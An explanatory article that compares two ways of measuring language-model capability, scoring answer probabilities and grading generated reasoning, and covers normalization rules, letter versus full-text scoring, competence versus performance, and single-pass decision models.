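# Written reasoning or answer probabilities: two ways of measuring what a language model can do

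## What are the two ways of measuring, and what is each trying to measure?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given the start of a passage, it produces a probability for every possible next piece, and software uses those probabilities to pick one piece after another, producing essays, proofs and computer programs. Researchers can therefore measure what a model can do in two ways. They can check the probability it gives to the correct answer, without letting it write anything, or they can let it write, usually with its reasoning before its answer, and grade what it writes. The two methods often give different results for the same model and question, and researchers disagree about which better reflects what the model can do.

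### Tokens, probabilities and replies

The pieces of text are called tokens. They can be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks, and each model has a fixed vocabulary of them. A forward pass is one run of the network over the text so far. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe the output of a forward pass as a list of scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

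The probability of a longer string comes from multiplication. For three tokens,

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁, x₂),

where the bar means "given". Long products shrink towards zero, so researchers usually take logarithms, and the log-probabilities of successive tokens simply add. Likelihood scoring means choosing or grading an answer by these numbers, with nothing generated. It is cheap: as *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) points out, a fixed answer takes a single forward step, because the evaluator already has all its tokens and the network can process them together.

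To generate text, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text, runs the network again and repeats. In sampling, it picks each token at random in proportion to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature makes the choice more or less random. In greedy decoding, it always picks the most likely token. A reply of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes, and each pass can use everything the model has already written.

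Models also differ in how far their training went. A base model has learned only to predict text, so it continues whatever it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a base model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. In another example, Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006 with George W. Bush, then drifts into gambling law and calendar trivia. The model clearly has the knowledge, but a strict grader of the whole reply might well mark it wrong.

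Developers produce an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on questions and suitable responses. They add reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to produce a reasoning model. The model attempts each problem many times, and training makes the attempts that ended correctly more likely. According to Lambert, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were the first successes of this kind. Such models write a long chain of thought (CoT), which is reasoning generated token by token before the final answer, without being asked to.

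With other models, the evaluator's prompt (the text that the model receives) matters more. A few-shot prompt contains some solved examples before the real question, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. For a base model, the examples also show what form an answer should take. In zero-shot CoT, evaluators ask for written reasoning without giving examples, using an instruction such as "Let's think step by step". Elicitation is the general word for the prompts, examples, token budgets and training that bring out an ability in a test.

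### One problem, measured both ways

A baker fills 6 trays with 14 rolls each and sells 19 rolls. How many are left? The answer is 84 − 19 = 65. Suppose an evaluator gives this problem to a small model, adds "Answer:", and reads the probabilities for the next token. The probabilities below are invented for a model in which each number is one token.

| Next token after "Answer:" | Probability (invented) | Log-probability |
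|---|---|---|
| 84 | 0.24 | −1.43 |
| 75 | 0.17 | −1.77 |
| 65 | 0.11 | −2.21 |
| 55 | 0.08 | −2.53 |

The most likely token is 84, the number of rolls before the sale. If these four numbers were the options of a multiple-choice question, likelihood scoring would select 84 and mark the model wrong. Greedy decoding would also print 84. Both methods produce a direct answer, meaning one with no written reasoning before it.

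Now the evaluator lets the same model write out its solution. It produces "6 trays of 14 rolls make 84 rolls. 84 − 19 = 65. Answer: 65", and a grader compares the last number with the answer key. The model could easily have made a mistake at three tokens in this solution. Suppose it gives probability 0.96 to 84 as the product, 0.97 to 65 after "84 − 19 =", and 0.99 to 65 after "Answer:". The chance of getting all three right is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 0.92.

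The network was the same in both tests, and only the text before the answer changed. The model gave 65 a probability of 0.11 after the question alone and 0.99 after the question and the working. Contrasting "probabilities" with "writing" is therefore a little misleading, because both methods depend on the model's probabilities. They differ in whether the model may add to the text before its answer is checked.

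The direct answer may fail on such an easy sum because one forward pass has to do both the multiplication and the subtraction inside a fixed stack of layers, with nowhere to write down the 84 in between. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, compare this to a student who fails a problem in mental arithmetic but solves it at once with pen and paper. They also cite theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal, who showed that transformers (the usual design of language models) cannot solve many sequential problems in a single pass. A large current model would get the baker's problem right without any working, but the same failure occurs on harder problems.

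In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) gave one of Alibaba's Qwen models a question that amounts to asking what number you should multiply 10 by in order to divide it by 2/3. The answer is 3/2. When instructed to think step by step, the model wrote 218 tokens and got it right. The researchers then obtained a forced answer by starting the model's reply for it, at the opening of the answer box, and stopping it after at most 16 tokens. The model put 10 × 3/2 in the box, which is wrong but contains the right fraction. It seems to have known how to divide by a fraction but committed to an answer before settling what the question asked for, so it would be too strong to conclude that the model could not do the problem in one pass.

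They also asked the same model for the final answer without any working, which is a requested answer. The model included working anyway, in a correct reply of 84 tokens. An evaluator who recorded that reply as a direct answer would have concluded that written reasoning added nothing.

### What each method is for

Likelihood scoring is meant to measure what a model has learned while requiring as little else of it as possible. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, describe test performance as a product of the model's underlying knowledge and its ability to interpret and carry out the task. A test that requires a model to follow instructions, keep to a format and stop in the right place measures those abilities along with the knowledge, which puts base models at the greatest disadvantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions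 a test of false belief (whether a person in a story holds a mistaken view) in which a base model may be unable to reply in the required form but still show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to alternative endings.

Grading generated answers is instead meant to measure how well a model does in something like ordinary use, where people have it write. Lambert reports that among developers, likelihood scoring is more common during pretraining, when the model cannot yet keep to a question-and-answer format, and that grading generated answers is standard afterwards.

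Sometimes researchers choose a method because of what they can access, not what they want to measure. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) tests models on multiple-choice questions in higher mathematics. It uses likelihood scoring for models with public weights and generated text for closed models, because the researchers could not access the closed models' probabilities. A comparison across the two groups therefore mixes a difference between models with a difference between methods.

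Four benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) come up again and again in this research:

- GSM8K contains grade-school word problems like the baker's, 1,319 of them in its test set.
- MATH-500 contains 500 harder problems, from mathematics competitions.
- MMLU contains four-option multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.
- BIG-Bench Hard contains 27 tasks of logic and language.

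Evaluators can run the same benchmark in different ways. On MMLU, for example, they used to look only at the answer letter (A, B, C or D), either by measuring its probability or by having the model generate it as a single token. Lambert describes how they moved to letting the model reason at length and then extracting the letter. Two MMLU scores from different years may therefore come from the same questions but very different methods.

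### Three meanings of "capability"

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a survey of the science for policymakers, uses "capability" to mean the range of things an AI system can do and how well it does them. Whether the model in the baker's example has the capability to solve the problem depends on which of three things the word means, and much of the dispute over the two methods comes from people switching between these meanings without saying so.

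Capability can mean what is encoded in a model's weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. In this sense, a model may have an ability that a given test fails to bring out. Cognitive scientists have long drawn this distinction between competence and performance, and Millière and Rathkopf define competence, for machines, as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) similarly separates latent capabilities, which prompting or direct intervention on the network can bring out, from absent ones, which need new training. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) moves further from test scores by treating a capability as a hidden property that explains and predicts success across tasks, including new ones. Nobody can observe such a property directly. In the example, the weights seem to encode the multiplication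 and the subtraction, since the model performs each step almost without fail.

In a narrower sense, what a model can do is what it can compute in one forward pass. The baker's model falls short in this sense because its most likely answer is 84. It gives the right answer, 65, a probability of 0.11, so sampling would produce it about one time in nine, but that is weak evidence of ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token uniformly at random. It has some chance of printing any correct answer, but nobody would say it can do much. They conclude that ability requires reliable success.

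Finally, capability can mean what the model can achieve when it may write out its reasoning. The example model manages 92% on this problem. Capability in this sense has no single value, because it depends on how much the model may write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the effective capabilities of reasoning systems can change after development, as users allow more computation per answer. Its example is a model called s1, which did better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when given more computation for each.

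A model can also use more computation without writing more. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, Huginn-0125, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can run part of its network repeatedly before it produces a token. In one test sentence, someone who makes lamps by putting glow sticks in jars has to buy larger jars because something was too big, and the model had to identify what was too big. It gave "jars" the higher likelihood after a few internal rounds, but favored the correct answer, "glow sticks", after more rounds. The evaluators used only likelihood scoring and the model wrote nothing, yet the result depended on how many rounds it ran. A low likelihood score can therefore result from too little computation as well as from missing knowledge.

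People can easily slip from one meaning to another. Someone who sees a model give a poor direct answer and concludes that it "can't do arithmetic" has moved from a claim about one forward pass to a claim about the weights. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the general mistake of treating every failure on a test as proof that the competence is missing.

The same mistake is also made in the other direction. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared likelihood scoring with generated answers on multiple-choice tasks, and concluded that likelihood scoring "significantly bottlenecks the model's inherent problem-solving capabilities". The higher scores for generated answers are evidence of what models achieve when they can write. Calling that ability "inherent" is a claim about the weights, which needs further argument because the writing may have supplied part of the ability.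 Millière and Rathkopf face the same difficulty. They take the gap between answers with and without a chain of thought as a sign of latent capabilities, but also report that each extra token, in theory, expands what the model can compute. If so, a model that succeeds with writing may not have had the full ability beforehand.

Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluators should state their theory of capability before they interpret any score. They write the result on a question as

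φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + ε,

where θ is the model's ability on that question, s(x) the effect of the wording, r(h) the effect of settings such as temperature, g(c) the effect of the surrounding context, and ε random error. Most evaluators, they say, just average the scores and call the average capability, as if the middle terms were zero. The equation is useful here because written reasoning could go in two places. Count it as part of θ, and a direct answer underestimates the model. Count it as one more condition of the test, alongside temperature, and the score with reasoning overstates what the network can do by itself. More data will not decide between these, since they answer different questions.

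Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the function from tokens to scores, and treat everything around it, including the prompt and the sampling, as background conditions. On this view, a chain-of-thought prompt changes how evaluators elicit an ability but not the ability itself. They regard the boundary between model and background as largely a convention, though, and suggest that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations of a model may as well count as part of it. Ariel and colleagues report that three leading developers now sell flagship models that reason unless told otherwise, and that users can no longer turn the reasoning off. If nobody outside the company can test such a model without its written reasoning, the rule has the awkward consequence that the reasoning is part of the model and only the developer can measure the bare network.

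## How is an answer scored from probabilities, and what distorts the score?

In the baker's problem, each of the four candidate answers was a single token, so the evaluator could compare their probabilities directly. Most answers have several tokens and differ in length, so evaluators need a rule for combining the token probabilities into one score per answer. The common rules often select different answers.

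### From prompt to score

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for testing base models, use a school science question as an illustration. It asks what Earth's core mostly consists of, and the options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz. To score such a question, an evaluator goes through these steps:

1. Write the prompt, which contains any solved examples, then the question, then "Answer:".
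2. Append one option and run the network over the whole string, which gives a probability for each token in view of the tokens before it.
3. Take the log-probabilities of the option's own tokens, ignore those of the prompt, and add them up.
4. Repeat this for the other options and select the one with the highest total.

Accuracy is the share of questions on which the selected option matches the answer key. For an option a made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, following a prompt x, the raw sum is

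S(a) = log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁).

This is the log-probability that the model would produce exactly that string next. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so every extra token can only lower the sum, and long options tend to lose. The usual remedy is the per-token mean,

M(a) = S(a) / n.

(The same average over ordinary text, with its sign reversed, is the logarithm of perplexity.)

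Another remedy compares the option's probability with and without the question:

PMI(a) = S(a) − log P(a | u),

where u is a neutral prompt, such as "Answer:" on its own. PMI stands for pointwise mutual information, and it measures how much the question raised the probability of the option. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, made the case for using it widely. They found that a model's estimates with no context at all varied wildly, so they chose a short u to suit each task, such as "because" for questions about causes.

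The three rules can disagree completely. The numbers below are invented.

| Option | Tokens | Raw sum | Without the question | Per-token mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | **−2.0** | −2.5 | −2.0 | 0.5 |
| B | 4 | −4.0 | −5.0 | **−1.0** | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | −3.0 | −9.0 | −1.5 | **6.0** |

The raw sum selects A, the most probable string. The mean selects B, the least probable string of the three, because its tokens were the easiest to predict on average. Mutual information selects C, which the model would hardly ever produce without the question. The question makes C about 400 times more likely, compared with less than 3 times for B. If C is the correct answer, the model gets the question right only under mutual information.

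*Multiple choice normalization*, a blog post by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, points out that the mean also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Two models could give every string the same probability and still get different means, because one splits "whirlpool" into two tokens and the other into three. EleutherAI's testing software therefore divides by the length in bytes, which for plain English text is the number of characters, and reports this score next to the raw one.

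### One answer, many wordings

Holtzman and colleagues used mutual information to address a problem they call surface form competition. A model spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible strings, so different wordings of the same answer take probability from each other. One of their questions is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but a model will give much of its probability to "bathtub", which is not on the list. They also report that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher when "USA" is written as "U.S. of A."

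To test this explanation, the researchers reversed the order of some questions. An item in COPA, a benchmark on causes and effects, asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 a.m. GPT-3 gave the crowd the higher probability. The researchers then put each cause first and scored the words "the bar closed" after it. Both scores were now for the same string, so no wording could compete with another, and 3 a.m. scored higher. Changing the time to 3:30 lowered that option's log-probability from about −16 to about −20 in the original version, but left it at about −12 in the reversed one.

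The full benchmark supports the explanation less well than this example does. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of the raw sum in only four of the eight models. In the largest GPT-3, the raw sum's accuracy fell slightly, from 85.2% to 83.6%, while scoring by mutual information reached 89.2% on the original questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the original questions are more naturally phrased. They may be right, but then the reversal changed how natural the questions were as well as the competition between wordings.

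*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) tested a more direct way to reduce competition between wordings. When the prompt listed the options and included one solved example that did the same, models put nearly all their probability on the listed options, leaving almost none for rival wordings. Accuracy still did not always improve.

### No rule wins everywhere

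Holtzman and colleagues compared the rules on 16 test sets with models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. Mutual information came first or tied for first on between 62.5% and 86.7% of the sets, depending on the model. The exceptions are instructive. These are the accuracies of the largest GPT-3, in percent:

| Benchmark | Raw sum | Per-token mean | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2 | 43.8 | **58.0** |
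| HellaSwag (how does a passage continue?) | 57.6 | **77.2** | 53.5 |
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | **73.5** | 67.0 | 63.3 |

An option's likelihood without the question biases scores on some benchmarks but helps identify the right answer on others. It helps on HellaSwag because the wrong options are machine-written passages that stay on topic but read strangely. Scoring by mutual information subtracts this likelihood and so removes useful evidence. The likelihood also helps on ARC-Easy, where the right answers are often stock phrases.

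Correcting for length can also distort the score. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias* (Oostermeijer, 2026) found that dividing by length often over-corrects and ends up favoring long answers. The paper's alternative assumes an explicit probability distribution over answer lengths and calculates each option's probability under it. This reduced length bias without extra runs of the network. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. Length correction and mutual information both raised accuracy when the correct option was shorter and lowered it when the correct option was longer. On average, accuracy rose only slightly or fell.

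Gu and colleagues responded by fixing one scoring rule per benchmark. Across 15 base models, dividing by the number of characters always worked best on HellaSwag and mutual information always worked best on OpenBookQA, so they adopted those rules for those benchmarks. This makes results comparable between laboratories but doesn't make them right, because a rule that gives higher scores may simply suit the quirks of a benchmark's wrong answers. EleutherAI notes that GPT-3's developers used mutual information on only three benchmarks and gave no justification except that it improved performance.

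### Scoring the letter or the full text

Evaluators can avoid most of these problems by listing the options in the prompt with letters and scoring only the letter. All candidates are then equally short, and each has one standard form. The model can also compare the options, which it needs to do if one of them is "none of the above". In full-text scoring as described so far, the prompt doesn't list the options.

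Full-text and letter scoring can give very different results. Gu and colleagues collected published results on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of school science questions. Llama 3 8B scored 60.2% in one source that used full-text scoring and 78.6% in another that used letters, both with 25 solved examples in the prompt. Llama 2 13B scored about the same as Llama 3 8B with full-text scoring, at 59.4%, but 11 points lower with letters.

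Switching from scoring an option's full text to scoring its letter changes both what the model sees and what the evaluator scores. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) separates these two changes with an intermediate method. If the right option is "(D) common octopus", the prompt lists it with its letter, but the evaluator scores the words "common octopus". Comparing this method with ordinary full-text scoring isolates the effect of showing the list, and comparing it with letter scoring isolates the effect of which string is scored.

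Scoring by letter also requires the model to connect each letter with its option, which small models often fail to do. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, tested models with fewer than two billion parameters (weights). On a two-option benchmark that always lists the correct answer first, SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% by letter. With the order reversed, it scored 0.5%, because it chose the first option almost every time. With full-text scoring, it got 47.6%, which is about chance.

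The purpose of that study was to find out what happens when developers compress a model by storing its weights less precisely. For the larger SmolLM2-1.7B, on the same 2,000 questions, compression to 4 bits appeared to

- raise accuracy by 9.8 points, using the mean log-probability of the full text;
- raise it by 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant, using the sum;
- lower it by 13.6 points, using letters in the original order;
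- lower it by 7.3 points, using letters averaged over both orders.

A researcher could therefore have reported a benefit, no effect or serious damage. Position preference explains only part of this variation, because letter and full-text scoring still disagreed when Abbas and colleagues averaged over every rotation of the options.

Letter scoring appears to work better with larger models. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) looked for test methods whose scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. When they compared methods in pairs on these criteria, full-text scoring won 76% of the time for models with 2 billion parameters and 61% for three models with 7 to 9 billion. Letter scoring's win rate rose from 20% to 38%. They treat the change as suggestive because they tested only three larger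 models.

The results also matter to developers, who often train several small models on different data and keep the data that produced the best one. Two plausible ways of testing ranked six Norwegian models largely in reverse order. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a collection of web text, ranked first under one method and last under the other. The methods also differed in other respects, including how the researchers combined scores across tasks, so the reversal cannot be attributed to letters alone.

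### When the first token is not the answer

Letter scoring assumes that the model is about to write a letter. A base model probably will write one after reading "Answer:", especially if the prompt includes solved examples. An instruction-tuned model may instead begin with "Sure" or with a refusal. The evaluator then compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at a point where the model was not going to write any of them.

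Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this matters. They took the most probable letter at the first token, let the model write its reply, and used a trained classifier to identify which option the reply chose. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed in up to 66.2% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, partly because it often declined to give an opinion. On MMLU, where the prompt asked for a single letter, they found the following:

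| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

*Look at the Text* (2024) reports a wider gap for Gemma 7B, which scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. Some of these gains could come from reasoning the models wrote before naming an option, but much of the problem is that the evaluator scored the first token when the answer came later in the text.

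Irrelevant details of the prompt also affect first-token scores. When Wang and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 a template ending in "Answer: C", the letter C had the highest first-token score about 85% of the time, while the written answers were more evenly spread. First-token scoring also hides refusals. The smallest Llama 2 refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but the method still recorded answers for it.

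These are old models, and mismatches were rarer in the more capable ones. But models still sometimes write something else before the answer. Ariel and colleagues found that 29 open-weight models, told in the strictest terms to show no working, answered at length about a third of the time. An evaluator can get around this by forcing the answer and reading the probabilities at that point.

### Same questions, different methods

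In *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared five methods on one set of questions about non-literal language, such as irony, metaphor and humor. They let the model reply freely and graded the replies by hand, scored the full text of each option, and scored each option's label. They also had the model rate each option on a five-point scale, and measured the similarity between the model's internal representations of each option and the question.

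No method was best throughout. For OpenAI's text-davinci-002, free replies, full-text scoring and label scoring each did best on some kinds of language. Label scoring did best in three of the four models. In the fourth, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, free replies did best, followed by full-text scoring and then label scoring. The ratings and the similarity measure offered little advantage. Tsvilodub and colleagues worry mainly that researchers who try several methods and report only one can reach a wide range of conclusions about whether models understand irony. They tested only 20 to 40 items per category, so the exact ranking of the methods should not carry much weight, but the disagreement between methods fits what other studies have found.

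The largest gap comes from medicine. Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025), in *HEAD-QA v2*, collected 12,751 questions from Spanish exams for specialist training in healthcare. They asked four models for the number of the correct option, and separately scored the options by mean log-probability. These are the accuracies on the English version, in percent:

| Model | Prompted answer | Option probabilities |
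|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.15 | 54.15 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 70.59 | 52.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.43 | 45.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.55 | 47.86 |

The two methods gave the largest model different information. The prompt listed all the options, whereas the probability method scored each option's text without showing the model the others. Correa-Guillén and colleagues give this as a reason for the 29-point gap between the model's scores. The gap therefore doesn't prove that probabilities understate what models know. It also doesn't prove that models need to write in order to think, because the prompted answers were direct answers, and asking for brief reasoning first lowered the largest model's score slightly, to 82.54%. Scoring the option numbers after the same prompt would show how much of the gap remains once both methods present the same information. Judging by the results on letter scoring,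 the remaining gap would probably be small.

### What the method is good for

Despite these distortions, likelihood scoring is still used because it takes little compute, suits base models, and always yields an answer. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* adds that the evaluator does not have to extract a choice from a wordy reply, and that the scores do not depend on random sampling. The scores are repeatable in practice, with small exceptions. Abbas and colleagues found that with one 8-bit compression method, changing which questions the computer processed together altered 0.8% to 6.4% of a model's choices, compared with at most 0.6% at normal 16-bit precision.

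The scores are also continuous. Suppose that during training the probability of the correct option rises from 0.05 to 0.30 while a wrong option stays at 0.35. Accuracy does not change, but the probability reflects the progress, which is useful early in training. In the comparisons by Qian and colleagues, the probability of the correct answer was the best measure 93% of the time for small models, and accuracy was best 6% of the time. For the larger models, the figures were 63% and 37%.

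Likelihood scoring has two limits that are harder to get around. It needs candidate answers, so it suits exams much better than proofs, essays or computer programs, where nobody can list the acceptable answers in advance. Even with a list, it only shows which candidate gets the highest score, and the model might not have produced any of them. It also needs access to the probabilities, which rules out many closed models. When researchers have access and can easily express a task in terms of probabilities, Hu and Levy advise against asking the model a question instead of measuring the probabilities directly.

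### Decision models

In 2026 likelihood scoring also became a product, in the form of decision models. A decision model takes a description of a situation, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in one forward pass, without writing any text. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) credits a model called Jev with introducing this interface. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, takes about 0.2 seconds per decision. Jev is meant to make the choices inside an AI agent, a program that acts in many steps, while a language model does the writing. Open copies followed within weeks, and *MMDM* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, lists models from Microsoft, Cloudflare and Liquid AI.

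Many of them score lettered options, as an evaluator does. *WenSight-Decision-1 for Direct Decisions under E-commerce Rules* (2026) describes a model that gives each option a letter and compares the network's scores for those letters at the next token. Its developers trained it to apply the rules of online shops, shuffling the options during training, and the same design can route requests to the right department. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes a different family, which reads the whole input at once and passes the result to a component built for choosing or scoring, instead of predicting the next token.

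Scoring answers from probabilities is attractive because it is fast. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) report in *this-that-model-1.0* that their own model decides in 31 milliseconds on a laptop's graphics processor. They also report that it is weak at multi-step arithmetic, where it scored 0.56 and larger hosted models scored 0.98 to 1.00.

Yang and colleagues investigated that weakness. Jev made no errors in finding a record in up to 20,000 tokens of text or in choosing among up to 64 options. They then gave it a log of people joining and leaving projects, and asked which projects one person belonged to at the end. With sixteen changes to combine, its accuracy fell to between 53% and 80%, depending on the length of the log. When they deleted everyone else's entries, it got every question right. A single pass can evidently combine sixteen changes, but it makes mistakes when similar records surround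 them. On logs of up to 8,000 tokens with two or more changes, writing out its reasoning first raised Qwen3.8-27B's score from 77%, measured from its letter probabilities, to 96%.

Yang and colleagues also sorted 738 realistic decisions by whether Qwen3.8-27B could get them right in one pass. Jev correctly answered 97.5% of the decisions Qwen could get right this way and 74% of the rest. The drop is clear, and every open decision model they tested showed it too. But 74% is too high to support their conclusion that Jev "cannot" make decisions that a language model makes only by writing out steps, even allowing for lucky guesses on questions with few options.

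People building agents can use answer probabilities to catch mistakes if wrong answers tend to get lower confidence than right ones. Yang and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer had lower confidence than a right one, where 0.5 is chance. For Jev's own mistakes on the project logs, the figure was 0.83, which is high enough to use low confidence to decide which cases to pass to a stronger model. When they added an outdated summary to the log, Jev usually followed the summary even though the log contradicted it, and the figure fell to 0.53.

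## When do probabilities show knowledge that a model's stated answers miss?

Likelihood scores change with the length, wording and format of the options, yet many researchers who study what models know about language trust these scores more than models' answers to questions. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) makes the main argument for this. A question tests not only whether a model has some piece of knowledge, but also whether it can understand the question, find the knowledge and report it. A wrong answer could come from a failure at any of these points, so it does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

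One example is the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are" rather than "is", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearer noun is singular. An evaluator can give a model only the phrase and compare its probabilities for "is" and "are". The evaluator can also quote the phrase, ask which word is most likely to come next, and compare the probabilities of the same two words as answers. A model that reported its own predictions perfectly would give the same probabilities both times, but a real model may not.

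Hu and Levy call answering such a question a metalinguistic judgment, which is a judgment about language rather than an ordinary use of it. People can have one ability without the other. For example, children recognize well-formed sentences long before they can explain a rule of grammar.

In both of the methods compared here, the model answers without writing out any reasoning. Even when Hu and Levy asked a question, they read the answer from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or "1" and "2". Their results are therefore evidence about which probabilities to read, and much less about whether to let a model reason in writing.

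### Four experiments

| Experiment | Material | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | 384 factual sentences and 222 news items | A butterfly is a flying insect with four large … |
| Semantic plausibility | 395 pairs | The archer released the arrow / interview |
| Syntax, judging one sentence at a time | 735 pairs | Every child has studied / have studied |
| Syntax, comparing two sentences | The same 735 pairs | The same |

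The news items were from March 2023, after the models' training, so the models could hardly have memorized them. Hu and Levy tested three sizes of Flan-T5, from 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models: text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. The direct method measured the probability of the word or sentence itself. They compared it with three kinds of prompt: a simple question, an instruction that began by calling the model a helpful writing assistant, and a longer question that put more text between the sentence and the answer.

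Measuring probabilities directly gave the best results in nearly every case. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted words best when given the instruction. The models' answers agreed less with their direct probabilities as the tasks and questions moved further from plain word prediction. Showing the two sentences side by side raised the accuracy of the prompted answers in every model that was above chance.

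The third experiment gives the direct method an advantage, because that method compares two sentences while each question covers only one. The fourth experiment is fairer, and the direct method still generally did better.

A smaller test in Mandarin had the opposite result. When text-davinci-003 compared two sentences, direct measurement was right about 60% of the time and questioning about 80%. Hu and Levy suggest that OpenAI had optimized the model for English, so a Chinese sentence on its own gave it too little context. If so, direct measurement can also miss knowledge. Hu and Levy conclude only that a model's failure to answer a question correctly does not prove that it lacks the knowledge.

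### Competence and performance

Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance famous in linguistics in the 1960s. For example, a tired speaker who makes an agreement error still knows the rule. Hu and Levy propose that if the distinction applies to language models at all, competence corresponds to the probabilities a model assigns to strings, and performance to its behavior when prompted.

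Hu and Levy also discuss an objection by the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a model's behavior directly reflects its competence. He says people can recover from an error if they get more time, but for a model "further time and resources are of no use". Hu and Levy take this to mean that the network computes the same distribution every time it receives the same text.

The distribution after "The keys to the cabinet" and the distribution after a question about that phrase come from the same weights and are equally repeatable. So although Katzir is right that a network does not get tired, repeatability doesn't settle which distribution should count as competence. Hu and Levy's choice is most convincing for knowledge of which strings belong to a language, and it needs a separate defense for other kinds of knowledge.

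### Small models have more trouble with the question

Hu and Frank borrowed a related idea, the task demand, from developmental psychology. A task demand is a feature of a test that makes it harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, putting an arithmetic problem into a story adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself harder. Infants of six to nine months can't yet talk, but they look towards objects that someone names, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand.

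Hu and Frank predicted that demanding tests would hold back weaker models most. They tested 13 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For word prediction and grammar, they compared asking the model questions with measuring its probabilities directly. For number patterns and trick questions, they compared having the model produce an answer with using its probabilities to choose among supplied options. As model size increased, the gap between the harder and easier formats shrank significantly for word prediction, grammar and number patterns, but not for trick questions. The grammar result was only just significant (p = 0.046, with the usual threshold at 0.05).

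Training had a similar effect. The researchers tested OLMo 7B at ten points during training. Its direct probabilities for the right next word quickly became high, while its performance on questions about the next word kept improving for longer. Testing with questions alone would have made the ability seem to develop later than it did.

### The dispute over grammaticality

The choice of method led to a public disagreement about whether models know English grammar. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. Half of the sentences were. They asked about each sentence ten times, which produced 2,400 answers:

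| Model | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% |

None of the models did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences, and they often changed their answers when asked again. The 80 people who took the same test were much more accurate on them, and their answers became more consistent as the questions were repeated. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules.

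Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested (a minimal pair) and checked which sentence the model gave a higher probability. The two davinci models now scored at or near 100% on every construction except center embedding, in which clauses nest inside one another. People had scored only 47.1% on those sentences. The difference in probability within a pair also correlated with how often people accepted a sentence, at about 0.7 in absolute value for both models.

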